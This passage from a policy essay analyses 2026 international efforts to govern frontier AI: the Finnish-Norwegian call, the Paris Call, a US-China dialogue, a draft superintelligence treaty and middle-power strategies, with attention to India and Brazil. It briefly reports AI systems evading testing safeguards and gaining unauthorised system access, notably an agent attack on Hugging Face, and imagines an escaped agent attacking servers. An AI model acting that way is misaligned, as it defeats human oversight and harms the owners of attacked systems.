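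The cost to India's reputation is harder to judge because it both joined the American grouping and stayed out of the Chinese one. Suppose an observer initially sees a 20 percent chance that India has moved into the American camp. A state in that camp would sign the San Francisco Declaration with probability 0.95, but an independent India that needs chips would also sign with probability 0.7. Its signature raises the observer's suspicion only to 25 percent. Suppose also that a state in the American camp would stay out of WAICO with probability 0.95, and an independent India with probability 0.6. The two decisions together raise the suspicion to 35 percent:

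P(American camp, given both decisions) = (0.2 × 0.95 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 35%

These figures are again illustrative. An observer who thinks that Pakistan's membership alone would have kept India out of WAICO would set the last probability higher and be less suspicious. India also hosted Xi and the other BRICS leaders in September, two months before it signed in San Francisco, which is evidence against its having joined the American camp. The same calculation would be unfair to Brazil, because India could have applied to join WAICO, but Brazil can join Pax Silica only if Washington and its partners admit it.

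## The September 2026 call for control of frontier AI, which India and Brazil did not sign at launch

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a call for stronger oversight of frontier AI on 21 September 2026, as governments gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. Its endorsers included Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa, which had helped to found the Chinese-led WAICO that July, and Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which would sign the American-led San Francisco Declaration that November. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, did not sign the call at its launch, nor did India or Brazil.

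### Three requests

The appeal fits on one page. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the signatories write that AI systems have recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, which describes incidents like the July attack on Hugging Face. They then make three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks.
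2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

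The call is not binding. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that it creates no agency and sets no technical thresholds. It is also vague about who would make testing "mandatory". The request for testing is addressed to companies, which can impose a test only on themselves. The passage addressed to governments mentions common standards but no new laws. A company could therefore satisfy the testing request with an internal rule and drop the rule a year later.

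The third request is the most ambitious. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb also prefers a body like the IAEA, within the UN, but he told Politico that he wanted to keep the options open so that people would not reject the idea just because the UN was involved. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* takes this remark as a reference to the White House. The call is worded just as cautiously, since it asks UN members to explore an institution without specifying that it should belong to the UN.

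InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that the organisers chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause. Støre came closer to asking for one in the call's announcement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), where he said that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control of them.

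### Twenty countries and the European Commission

News reports gave different counts of the countries that signed. The list has 22 names, but two are Finnish (Stubb and the prime minister, Petteri Orpo) and one is Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. That leaves 20 countries, the figure Stubb's office gave. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 21, apparently by counting Finland twice, and other outlets treated the 22 names as 22 countries. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* describes Singapore as the only Asian signatory, although Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates are also in Asia.

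| Group | Countries that signed at the launch |
|---|---|
| Founders of WAICO | Kazakhstan, Kenya, South Africa |
| Later signatories of the San Francisco Declaration | Australia, Singapore, United Arab Emirates |
| EU states | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, Netherlands, Spain |
| Others | Bahrain, Canada, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, Turkey |

The call stayed open to other leaders, and according to reports, 28 countries had joined by 1 October. It is not clear which countries these were, or whether India, Brazil or Britain has signed since.

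The original list of signatories is more varied than WAICO's or the San Francisco Declaration's. It includes two members of BRICS, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, so BRICS membership did not prevent India and Brazil from signing. But 11 of the 20 countries are in NATO, and an official in Beijing could reasonably describe the group as mostly Western. It includes no country from Latin America or South Asia. Together, the 20 countries have about half a billion people, roughly a third of India's population.

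The signatures of American allies are more informative here than they were for an American plan. Most of the companies that would have to submit to testing are American, and the US government opposes international control of AI, so one might have expected Germany, Canada and Australia not to sign. They took little risk, though, because the call was voluntary and some of the companies' own leaders were asking for restraint. The Straits Times notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI had all called days earlier for slower development.

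Eight of the 27 EU member states signed, and France, Italy and Poland were among the 19 that did not. Von der Leyen's signature showed the Commission's approval but did not commit the governments that had not signed. France's absence probably had little to do with the call's content, because seven weeks later President Emmanuel Macron sponsored a text with much the same demands.

### The contrast with Partners for Multilateralism

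India and Brazil did sign Partners for Multilateralism with European governments that week, a general declaration about international cooperation and UN reform. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) lists Kenya, Australia, Barbados and Canada among the other signatories and notes that the declaration is not specifically about AI.

The contrast rules out the explanation that India and Brazil did not sign the Finnish-Norwegian call because they were unwilling to sign anything alongside Western governments. It does not show that they rejected the call's proposals, because the two initiatives differed in other ways. A declaration in favour of multilateralism places no requirements on a country's AI companies. India and Brazil had also helped to create Partners for Multilateralism, whereas the AI call came from two Nordic governments.

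Authorship alone is not a satisfactory explanation either. India and Brazil both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which Britain organised, and India signed the Seoul ministers' statement on severe risks. Many governments, including Kenya, Australia and Canada, signed both September texts, so they evidently considered them compatible.

There is also a simpler possibility. Neither the call nor the announcement lists the governments that the organisers approached, and India and Brazil may have heard about it late or not at all. This matters for what an outsider should conclude. In the earlier illustration, an observer was 40 percent confident that a plan was even-handed, and a refusal by a non-aligned state lowered that to 23 percent. Suppose now that there is a 50 percent chance that nobody asked the state in time, and that this has nothing to do with the plan's fairness. The state's name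 would then be missing from an even-handed plan with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, and from a self-serving one with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. After seeing that the name is missing, the observer should believe:

P(even-handed, given absence) = (0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.6) = 0.28 / 0.85 ≈ 33%

Not signing at launch is therefore weaker evidence than refusing to sign. The evidence becomes stronger the longer a government leaves an open invitation unanswered.

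### What India said, and what Brazil did not

Neither India nor Brazil appears to have publicly explained why it did not sign at launch, so any account of their reasons is an inference from their statements on other subjects.

The best evidence of India's view is S. Jaishankar's speech to the General Assembly that month. Jahangir and Hendrix quote him as defending "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" by developing its own models and deployment strategies to suit national priorities. He added that AI would be part of India's partnerships with the Global South. A government that holds this view could worry about an international institution that sets standards and convenes states when a model crosses a threshold. India has no frontier model now, but if it trained one in five years, the institution might convene states to discuss it.

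The speech does not contradict the call, however. A country can develop its own models and still have independent experts test them, and the call lets each government write its own rules. Jaishankar's remark explains why India might have wanted different wording, such as a sentence protecting each state's right to develop AI, but it is a less convincing explanation of why India would reject the whole text.

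India may also have wanted to avoid irritating Washington while it depended on American chips. However, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the call in September and the American-led declaration in November, so supporting the call evidently did not exclude a country from the declaration. But India has no alliance to rely on and may have felt less secure than Australia did.

Brazil's absence is harder to explain, because the call was close to its existing positions. Its main AI bill imposes legal duties on high-risk systems, its diplomats want the UN to have a role in AI governance, and it supports a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Brazil was two weeks from a general election, which may have left its government little time for a foreign initiative. Brazil has said nothing to confirm this, and even a busy government could have signed a one-page text.

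Other governments' speeches show how much opinion varied outside the Western AI powers and China. The table draws on Jahangir and Hendrix's collection.

| Country | Position stated at the UN in September 2026 | Signed the call at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | Countries should move faster towards a UN convention on AI | Yes |
| South Africa | Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules | Yes |
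| India | Each nation may shape its own AI ecosystem | No |
| Barbados | Every state should have the opportunity to shape the rules | No |
| Bangladesh | Developing countries need technology transfer, skills and affordable access | No |
| DR Congo | The UN's Global Dialogue and a capacity-building fund deserve support | No |
| Pakistan | Slowing AI must not let a few countries or companies control access | No |
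| Nigeria | Fear of AI should not determine a country's technological future | No |
| Argentina | Governments should not regulate AI preemptively | No |

Turkey wanted a UN convention, which could bind its members and so went further than the call, but its foreign minister signed anyway. South Africa also signed, while Barbados, whose position was similar to South Africa's, did not. Governments' speeches about inclusion were therefore a poor guide to which of them would support the call.

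### The access objection to slowing AI

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told a Security Council briefing on AI on 23 September that Pakistan took the calls for a slowdown seriously, but warned that "Pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He worried that a few countries or companies would use a slower pace to control who gets the technology.

Whether a slowdown would have this effect depends on how governments design it. If the leading developers stop improving their models for a year and everyone else continues, the gap narrows. But if nobody may train a model beyond the current frontier without permission from a body that the leading countries control, those countries could approve their own companies' models and refuse everyone else's, which is the arrangement India objected to in the NPT.

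Testing rules can favour the leading developers because the cost of an evaluation takes up a larger share of a smaller developer's budget. If an independent evaluation cost $5 million, for example, it would add half a percent to the cost of a $1 billion training run, but 10 percent to the cost of a $50 million run by a smaller developer in Pakistan or India. Governments could largely avoid this by requiring the evaluation only above a capability threshold that smaller models don't reach, or by paying for it from a common fund.

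Nigeria went further than Pakistan. Vice President Kashim Shettima, delivering President Bola Tinubu's statement, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He acknowledged that people could use AI to wage war, but said it could also transform healthcare, education, agriculture, governance and productivity. This is a reasonable complaint about a debate in which hypothetical disasters get more attention than clinics without doctors. It is a weaker argument against testing frontier models, because Nigerian hospitals and schools that use foreign models have few ways of their own to check them. Independent evaluations would help them even if there were no risk of catastrophe.

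The call partly addresses the objection about access. The signatories want to manage the risks without widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, and their second request covers access to expertise and evaluation. But they offer no money, computing power or models, so a government that wanted help had no more reason to sign this text than the New Delhi declaration. Kenya and South Africa signed anyway, so access was evidently not a condition for every African government, though it may have been for others.

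Pakistan's warning applies more directly to Amodei's proposal to pace frontier development than to the Finnish-Norwegian call, which does not propose a slowdown. The warning would also apply to the call if the proposed institution gained the power to stop a model that had crossed a threshold. The call mentions only convening states and does not specify what they could do once they met.

### Washington, Beijing and the UN

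Stubb hoped to bring in the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. He told Politico that guardrails were in both countries' interest, and he launched the call three days before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet in Washington. According to Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global për të menaxhuar rreziqet*, both governments had already rejected calls to slow AI development for safety. The call did not ask for a slowdown, so either government could have signed it without changing that position.

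The American objection to an international institution was older and more fundamental. At a Security Council debate in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. An institution with the power to verify what American companies do would be hard to reconcile with that position, even if it were outside the UN. Leaving the institution's form open may have made the proposal less objectionable to Washington, but probably not acceptable.

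China's stated policy was much closer to the third request. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative supported discussions within the UN framework on creating an international institution to govern AI. China's absence from the call is therefore more surprising than that of the United States. China may have disliked the demand for outside evaluators with access to its companies' models, or may have preferred to promote WAICO. It may also have seen no reason to accept a commitment that the United States had not. These are guesses, since the text gives no reason for any country's absence.

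Stubb's flexibility about the UN also had a drawback. Leaving the institution unspecified might attract a government that distrusts the UN, but China and Brazil both want the UN to have a role, and many smaller states have no seat in the alternatives. Støre suggested that the G7 (seven rich democracies) and the G20 were more focused than the UN. India and Brazil belong to the G20 but not the G7. Barbados belongs to neither, so it would have no say if those groups set the rules, although its prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted every state to help shape them.

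UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the call on the day it launched and endorsed exploring an institution. This gave the call some standing with governments that had not signed. His support was hardly surprising, though, because the call asked UN members to consider something that he already favoured and that might enlarge the UN's role.

The Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch objected that governments could act without a new agreement. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that societies' loss of control over AI companies mattered more than any loss of control over the technology. He said a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, during which the companies could carry on. The EU and the United States could already enforce European AI law and existing laws against computer attacks. In his view,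 the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would quickly end irresponsible behaviour.

Spielkamp's argument is strongest against the signatories with the most power to act on it. Von der Leyen signed a call for companies to test their models while leading the institution that enforces the EU's AI Act. Kenya and Singapore have much less leverage over an American developer, which could withdraw from their markets. Laws against hacking mostly apply after somebody has broken into a system, whereas the signatories want tests beforehand. Enforcing current law would be a quicker first step for the EU, and governments could negotiate a wider agreement at the same time.

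### The Paris Call of November

The main follow-up in 2026 came from France. On 9 November Macron met, partly by video, with about fifty political leaders, company executives, researchers and civil society representatives. The meeting ended with the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists six countries that signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. All except France had signed the September call.

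Ten AI companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Canada's Cohere, while Google and Meta did not. This was the main advance on the September text, which had only asked companies to act. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes what each group promised:

- Governments, developers and researchers would create a common framework for evaluating and managing risks, with particular attention to cyberattacks, to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to loss of control.
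- The signatories would publish test results that were not sensitive in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.
- Developers would disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, admit qualified independent evaluators, and build in ways to shut the models down.
- Governments would open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

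Outsiders will be able to check some of these promises, for example by looking for a company's test results in a public repository. But according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*) that he had no objection to the declaration's contents, but that such promises would not work without regulators to follow them up.

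The Paris Call included this detail but had far fewer supporters. None of its six governments was a known founder of WAICO or among the signatories of the San Francisco Declaration when it appeared six days later. BetaKit's list of supporters does not include Kenya, South Africa, Singapore or Germany, which had all backed the September call. Global News also names Japan as a supporter, but Japan more likely attended without signing. Its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to overseeing models.

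ABC Color's account named the leaders of Britain and Sierra Leone and the American treasury secretary among the participants, but nobody from India, Brazil or China. The absence of India and Brazil is somewhat more telling this time, because they had had seven weeks since the first call to consider the idea. It is unclear, however, whether Macron invited them. Like the September call, the Paris text remained open to new signatories.

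Britain wants to take up the subject in 2027, when it will hold the G20 presidency. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, did not sign the September call at the launch, but told the General Assembly that he would seek a single set of global principles and standards for AI. As G20 members, India and Brazil will be able to negotiate the text from the first draft. The United States and China will too, and because the G20 adopts its declarations by consensus, any of the four could block the call's requests for mandatory testing and an international institution.

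## Designs for an AI agreement: the two leading powers first, or the middle powers first

The calls of September and November 2026 did not settle who would write or enforce binding rules for frontier AI. Some researchers want the United States and China to agree first, before bringing in everyone else. Others want middle powers to start and to use their markets and supply chains to draw the two leading powers in. A third proposal would have middle powers verify the promises that the United States and China make to each other.

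### A draft treaty led by the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, believes that superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task) would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), contains the text of a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades.

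The draft sorts the training of AI models by the number of computing operations it takes:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must report its plans, code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing.
- Below 10²², developers need no permission.

Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be housed in a declared facility open to inspection. Working at full speed, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster would be little use for a large training run. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, because those methods would let developers reach dangerous capabilities with fewer operations.

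These limits would apply to American and Chinese companies too, which makes the draft fairer than the NPT in one respect. Companies could keep using the 50 to 100 larger models that already existed in mid-2025, but they could not retrain them heavily.

Countries would have unequal power over decisions. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would appoint the head of a technical body, set policy and approve surprise inspections. Each member would have a veto. They could invite other parties to join discussions, and could later add members with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development". An Indian company planning a medium-sized training run would need a Chinese inspector's permission, but India would have no say over a run in China.

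Countries that joined would get access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses and some form of security benefit, while the council members paid the regime's regular budget. Countries that refused could not own or operate large clusters of AI chips. They might also face sanctions and visa bans, and members could take further steps to disrupt a project that seemed to be heading for superintelligence.

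### The case for two decision-makers

Scher and colleagues give two main reasons for such a small council. No agreement can work without the United States and China, so the two would dominate it regardless of its terms. A small council can also change the rules quickly, which it would need to do often. Past trends suggest that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would therefore have to fall to about 4 × 10²⁴ after three years just to keep models of the same capability out of reach.

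Giving more members a veto would make such changes harder. If each council member independently approved a sensible change 90 percent of the time, two members would both approve it 81 percent of the time, all five members of a larger council 59 percent, and all ten members of a still larger one only 35 percent.

This is a good argument against giving many countries a veto, but not for limiting seats to two countries. India and Brazil could be voting members of a larger council that decided by majority, perhaps with separate majorities of the leading powers and of everyone else, as in the Montreal Protocol's fund. The draft also lets the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately for thirty days, which would give a larger council some time to vote.

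The draft's reading of precedent is weakest on this point. Scher and colleagues write that the council "emulates the NPT's Board of Governors", but that board belongs to the IAEA. It has 35 members and no veto, and India has long sat on it despite never having joined the NPT. A council of two members, each with a veto, is closer to the superpowers' joint chairmanship of the Geneva disarmament committee in the 1960s, which India remembers less favourably.

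Scher and colleagues are more cautious about precedents, saying that earlier treaties show that similar mechanisms are feasible, not that they would work for AI. They note that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all built nuclear weapons outside the NPT, and argue that an AI agreement could not tolerate even one such exception. The draft therefore puts heavy pressure on countries that refuse to join, but the need to include them also gives them some bargaining power. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer might catch up in a couple of years. The models India might build could matter to this treaty much as the CFCs it might have produced mattered in 1990.

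### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Scher and colleagues accept that there is no political will for their treaty yet. They suggest beginning with transparency and confidence-building, and the US and Chinese governments started to discuss something similar in 2026. Their negotiators talked about AI during trade consultations that September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

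At the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports, but kept using "artificial intelligence" in the same statement. The White House gave no starting date for the channel, and InfoCom notes that the incidents it covers and the information each side must share had not been defined.

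Donald Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China by at least a year and would not be "putting on brakes". The draft treaty's estimate was about six months. A president who thinks his country is well ahead has less reason to accept a council on which China can veto American proposals.

The next meeting was in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Afterwards he instead announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

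The Shenzhen agreement goes further than the one Joe Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But both governments included the 2024 agreement in their written accounts, whereas VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no written statement that mentioned the Shenzhen one. "Involved" could also mean anything from choosing each target to pressing a button when the software recommends it.

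The Shenzhen talks produced less on civilian AI. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes Xi as wanting closer coordination against safety risks so that AI always stays under human control. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, China's account of the talks included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough. There seems to be no public report of a separate session of the dialogue that month.

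Meanwhile the rivalry continued. Three days before the meeting, Washington tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes how the two leaders differed. Trump said at the summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

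This is still far from the two-power settlement that India fears, because Washington and Beijing have not agreed on rules for anyone else. But the incident channel shows on a small scale what worries India. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked servers in several countries, Beijing might get a warning through it, while New Delhi and Brasília would have to rely on other contacts.

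### Pressure through markets and supplies

Robert Trager and colleagues worked out in 2023 how states could enforce AI standards through trade, in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They did not write the proposal specifically for middle powers, but middle powers could start it without the United States or China. It would work as follows:

1. The founding states create an International AI Organization and agree on standards for how a government should oversee AI developers.
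2. The organisation certifies whole jurisdictions that meet the standards, instead of individual companies.
3. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from an uncertified jurisdiction.
4. They can also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to it.
5. Governments outside then have a commercial reason to seek certification.

The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions worked similarly, but there the largest economies pressured smaller ones. If the EU, India and Brazil started this scheme and the United States stayed out, the third step could cover nearly every American product designed or programmed with AI. Few governments would risk a trade war on that scale to enforce a testing standard.

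Alex Amadori and colleagues (2025) designed a coalition with a more drastic aim in *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its members would give up superintelligence themselves and restrict trade with states outside the agreement. The restrictions would hurt outsiders more as the coalition grew, until even a leading power had reason to join. The coalition would be hardest to start, because the restrictions would hurt its own members most while it was small.

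A narrower scheme would apply only to the models. The coalition would bar companies from selling a frontier model to residents of member countries until independent experts had tested it. Members could share the work through the existing network of government AI testing bodies, so that one evaluation would serve every market. Pooling resources would help them less with building competing models, because they have little of the world's computing power.

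Pooled testing creates no pressure unless some government is willing to keep a model off the market when it fails. Schwab and colleagues find that almost none of the evaluation bodies in the twenty jurisdictions they studied has the power to act on its results.

| Design | Who decides | Who may join | What members must do | What members receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft superintelligence treaty | The United States and China, each with a veto | Every state | Stop large training runs and open chip facilities to inspectors | Permitted AI infrastructure and protection from sanctions |
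| Certification of jurisdictions | The certifying organisation's members | Any state that meets the standard | Oversee developers and restrict trade with uncertified states | Trade with other certified states |
| Shared condition on model sales | The coalition's governments | Any government that enforces the condition | Keep untested frontier models off the market | Shared test results and a stronger bargaining position |
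| US–China dialogue | The two governments | Nobody else so far | Talk, and warn each other of serious incidents | Warnings and exchanges on testing |

### How much leverage the middle powers have

Whether a company accepts a condition on sales depends on how much it would lose by refusing and on whether it expects the coalition to carry out its threat. It should comply if

p × R > C

where p is the probability that the coalition enforces its rule, R is the company's revenue there, and C is the cost of complying. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an American developer earns $15 billion a year in the coalition, $12 billion of it in the EU, and that testing and delay would cost $3 billion. It should comply if it thinks the chance of enforcement is above 20 percent. Without India and Brazil, the figure rises only to 25 percent. On these numbers their markets add little pressure. They would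 contribute more by making the rule look like something other than European protectionism, and by making it harder for Washington to punish the EU alone.

As Schwab and colleagues summarise it, Anton Leicht's critique of the middle-power strategy is that international instruments cannot bind an American government that treats control over its own AI industry as a strategic imperative. He also argues that European technology rules spread abroad when few politicians cared about them, whereas many now care about AI. If Washington threatened to penalise a company for accepting foreign tests, the cost of complying (C in the calculation above) might rise to $10 billion, and the company should then comply only if it thought enforcement at least 67 percent likely. The same pressure would make European governments less likely to enforce the rule.

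Leicht would rather have these countries govern how people use AI. That is realistic, and most of them already do it. In Schwab and colleagues' sample, prohibitions cover the uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities. But rules about use would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which happened while OpenAI was still evaluating its agents. Leicht's strategy suits the risks of deployed products and leaves risks that arise before deployment to the two leading powers.

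Dependence on American models is a further weakness. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, gives an example from June 2026. Anthropic had extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government told the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited version. It later lifted the restriction, but those governments had learned how quickly they could lose a model they relied on.

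Winter-Levy and colleagues sort the possible futures by two variables, the speed of AI progress and the gap between the best models and cheap or open alternatives. They call fast progress with a large gap "Chokepoint World", and the other three combinations "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage". The size of the gap matters most for a condition on sales. A government can turn away an untested American model with little harm to its hospitals and companies if open models are nearly as good as the best ones. A large gap makes refusal more harmful and an American threat to withhold the model more frightening.

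Winter-Levy and colleagues think a position in the supply chain is useful in almost every future and most useful when the gap is large. The Dutch company ASML gives the EU such a position, and South Korea and Japan have others. India and Brazil have less to withhold. India has many AI engineers but cannot easily stop them from working for American companies, and Brazil's large reserves of rare earths are mostly still in the ground. Even ASML would be awkward to use as leverage, because the light source in its best machines comes from its own plant in California, and the United States could soon respond to a Dutch embargo with one of its own.

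The members' interests also differ. India has joined Pax Silica and Brazil has signed up to WAICO, while most EU states depend on American protection. They might agree to share test results but disagree about whether to block an American model or a Chinese one. A coalition could therefore start with a single duty, such as reporting incidents, but it would give up most of its leverage at first.

Chatham House researchers think binding coordination will become feasible only after an AI crisis that crosses borders, and only where governments can build on existing institutions. The Hugging Face attack, a mild test of this, prompted many speeches and two voluntary calls, but neither call produced a binding rule. Even if binding coordination requires a worse incident, middle powers could prepare by agreeing on tests and passing their own laws. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close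 the gaps in their domestic rules before they agree internationally. Countries still have a lot to do, since only five of the twenty jurisdictions have more than one provision in each of the four areas the paper examines.

### One training limit under both designs

Suppose governments banned training any model with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the draft treaty's limit. A developer with 20,000 H100s running at 40 percent of full speed would reach that limit in about five months. At 2025 prices the chips would cost roughly $625 million, which a large Indian or European company could afford. So although the limit would restrict American and Chinese developers first, it might soon restrict middle powers as well.

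| | If the United States and China write the limit | If middle powers write it |
|---|---|---|
| India | Joins once the text is settled. Could refuse Chinese inspectors, or demand a seat on the council | Helps to write the text. Could refuse to shut out American models its companies use |
| Brazil | Joins once the text is settled. Its Congress could refuse to ratify | Helps to write the text. Could refuse to restrict trade with China or the United States |
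| EU states | Needed early for control of chip-making equipment. The Netherlands could refuse to restrict exports | Supply most of the market pressure. Could refuse to enforce the limit against American companies |

Under the two-power design, India would probably object most to the inspectors. No Indian government is likely to let Chinese officials examine code and data in Indian laboratories while Chinese and Indian troops face each other in the Himalayas. India could ask for inspectors from other countries, or for a right to inspect in return.

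Refusing to sign the treaty would hurt India more than refusing to sign the NPT did. India could build a bomb with its own engineers and reactors, but it cannot yet make advanced AI chips, and the treaty would cut off its supply if it stayed out. The United States and China might therefore get India's signature without changing the text. As with the side payments discussed earlier, a signature given under such pressure would be weak evidence that India thought the treaty fair.

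Brazil would face the same pressure but has fewer plans to train large models, so it would give up less by signing. It might still object in principle, as it did to the NPT. The EU has the most leverage of the three, because the treaty depends on knowing where every new chip goes. If the Netherlands refused to license its exports of chipmaking machines on the treaty's terms, the United States and China would have to negotiate with the EU before finalizing the text.

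Under the middle powers' version, a company could still train a model above the limit in Texas and use it privately or sell it only to Americans. A condition on sales can change what companies sell abroad, but only the government where the training takes place can reliably stop the training. The coalition could, however, make an oversized model less profitable and write tests that a later treaty might adopt. If the United States and China then joined, India and Brazil would already have a vote on any change to the limit, and that vote would be hard to take away.

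### States that certify for both sides

If India will not accept Chinese inspectors and China distrusts American ones, a country that both sides trust could do the inspections. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that AI's opacity gives such countries an opening. Even developers cannot fully explain why a model behaves as it does, so regulators must rely on audits and certificates, much as medicines regulators rely on clinical trials without always knowing how a drug works. Whoever runs trusted audits gains influence without building the best models. Tran looks for this influence in three "technological swing states", countries with real technical capacity and ties to both leading powers.

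South Korea relies on delay and hedging. It makes over 60 percent of the world's memory chips, and in 2024 more than half of its semiconductor exports went to China. When the United States restricted chip equipment in 2022, Seoul obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories. This gave the companies time, but in 2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might revoke the waivers. Tran also counts South Korea's favoured status under the Biden administration's chip rule as protection, although Washington later cancelled the rule.

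Singapore practises what Tran calls selective alignment, working with different partners on different tasks. Its 2019 framework for governing AI became a template for industry groups, and its data centres and undersea cables make its rules hard for companies in the region to ignore. India practises normative intermediation, which means changing how others describe the problem. Tran's main example is India's 2023 G20 presidency, when India moved the discussion of AI from precaution towards development and inclusion, under slogans such as "AI for All".

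The three cases show that these countries can protect their own interests, write rules that others copy and influence the wording of declarations. None of them shows a country verifying an AI promise between the United States and China. South Korea was bargaining for its own companies. India's slogan appeared in later diplomacy, but so many developing countries wanted the same emphasis that it is hard to say how much India influenced this. Tran presents the comparison as an initial exploration rather than a full causal theory, and concedes that it gives too little attention to the EU.

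Certification would also require much more trust than any of these examples did. Inspectors would need to see unreleased models and records of how chips had been used, and each side would suspect them of passing secrets to the other. Beijing might reject Indian inspectors because of the border dispute and Pax Silica, and South Korean ones because of their country's alliance with the United States. Singapore has fewer enemies, but its economy depends on American cloud companies. A mixed team might do better, like the commission that supervised the armistice after the Korean War, for which each side chose two countries.

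In August 1986, India joined Argentina, Greece, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania in offering to send experts to American and Soviet nuclear test sites to monitor a halt to testing. The Soviet Union, which had already stopped testing, was receptive. The United States wanted to continue testing and did not take up the offer, so the six countries had no agreement to monitor. The United States and China have likewise not yet agreed on any limit for AI models that a third country could check.
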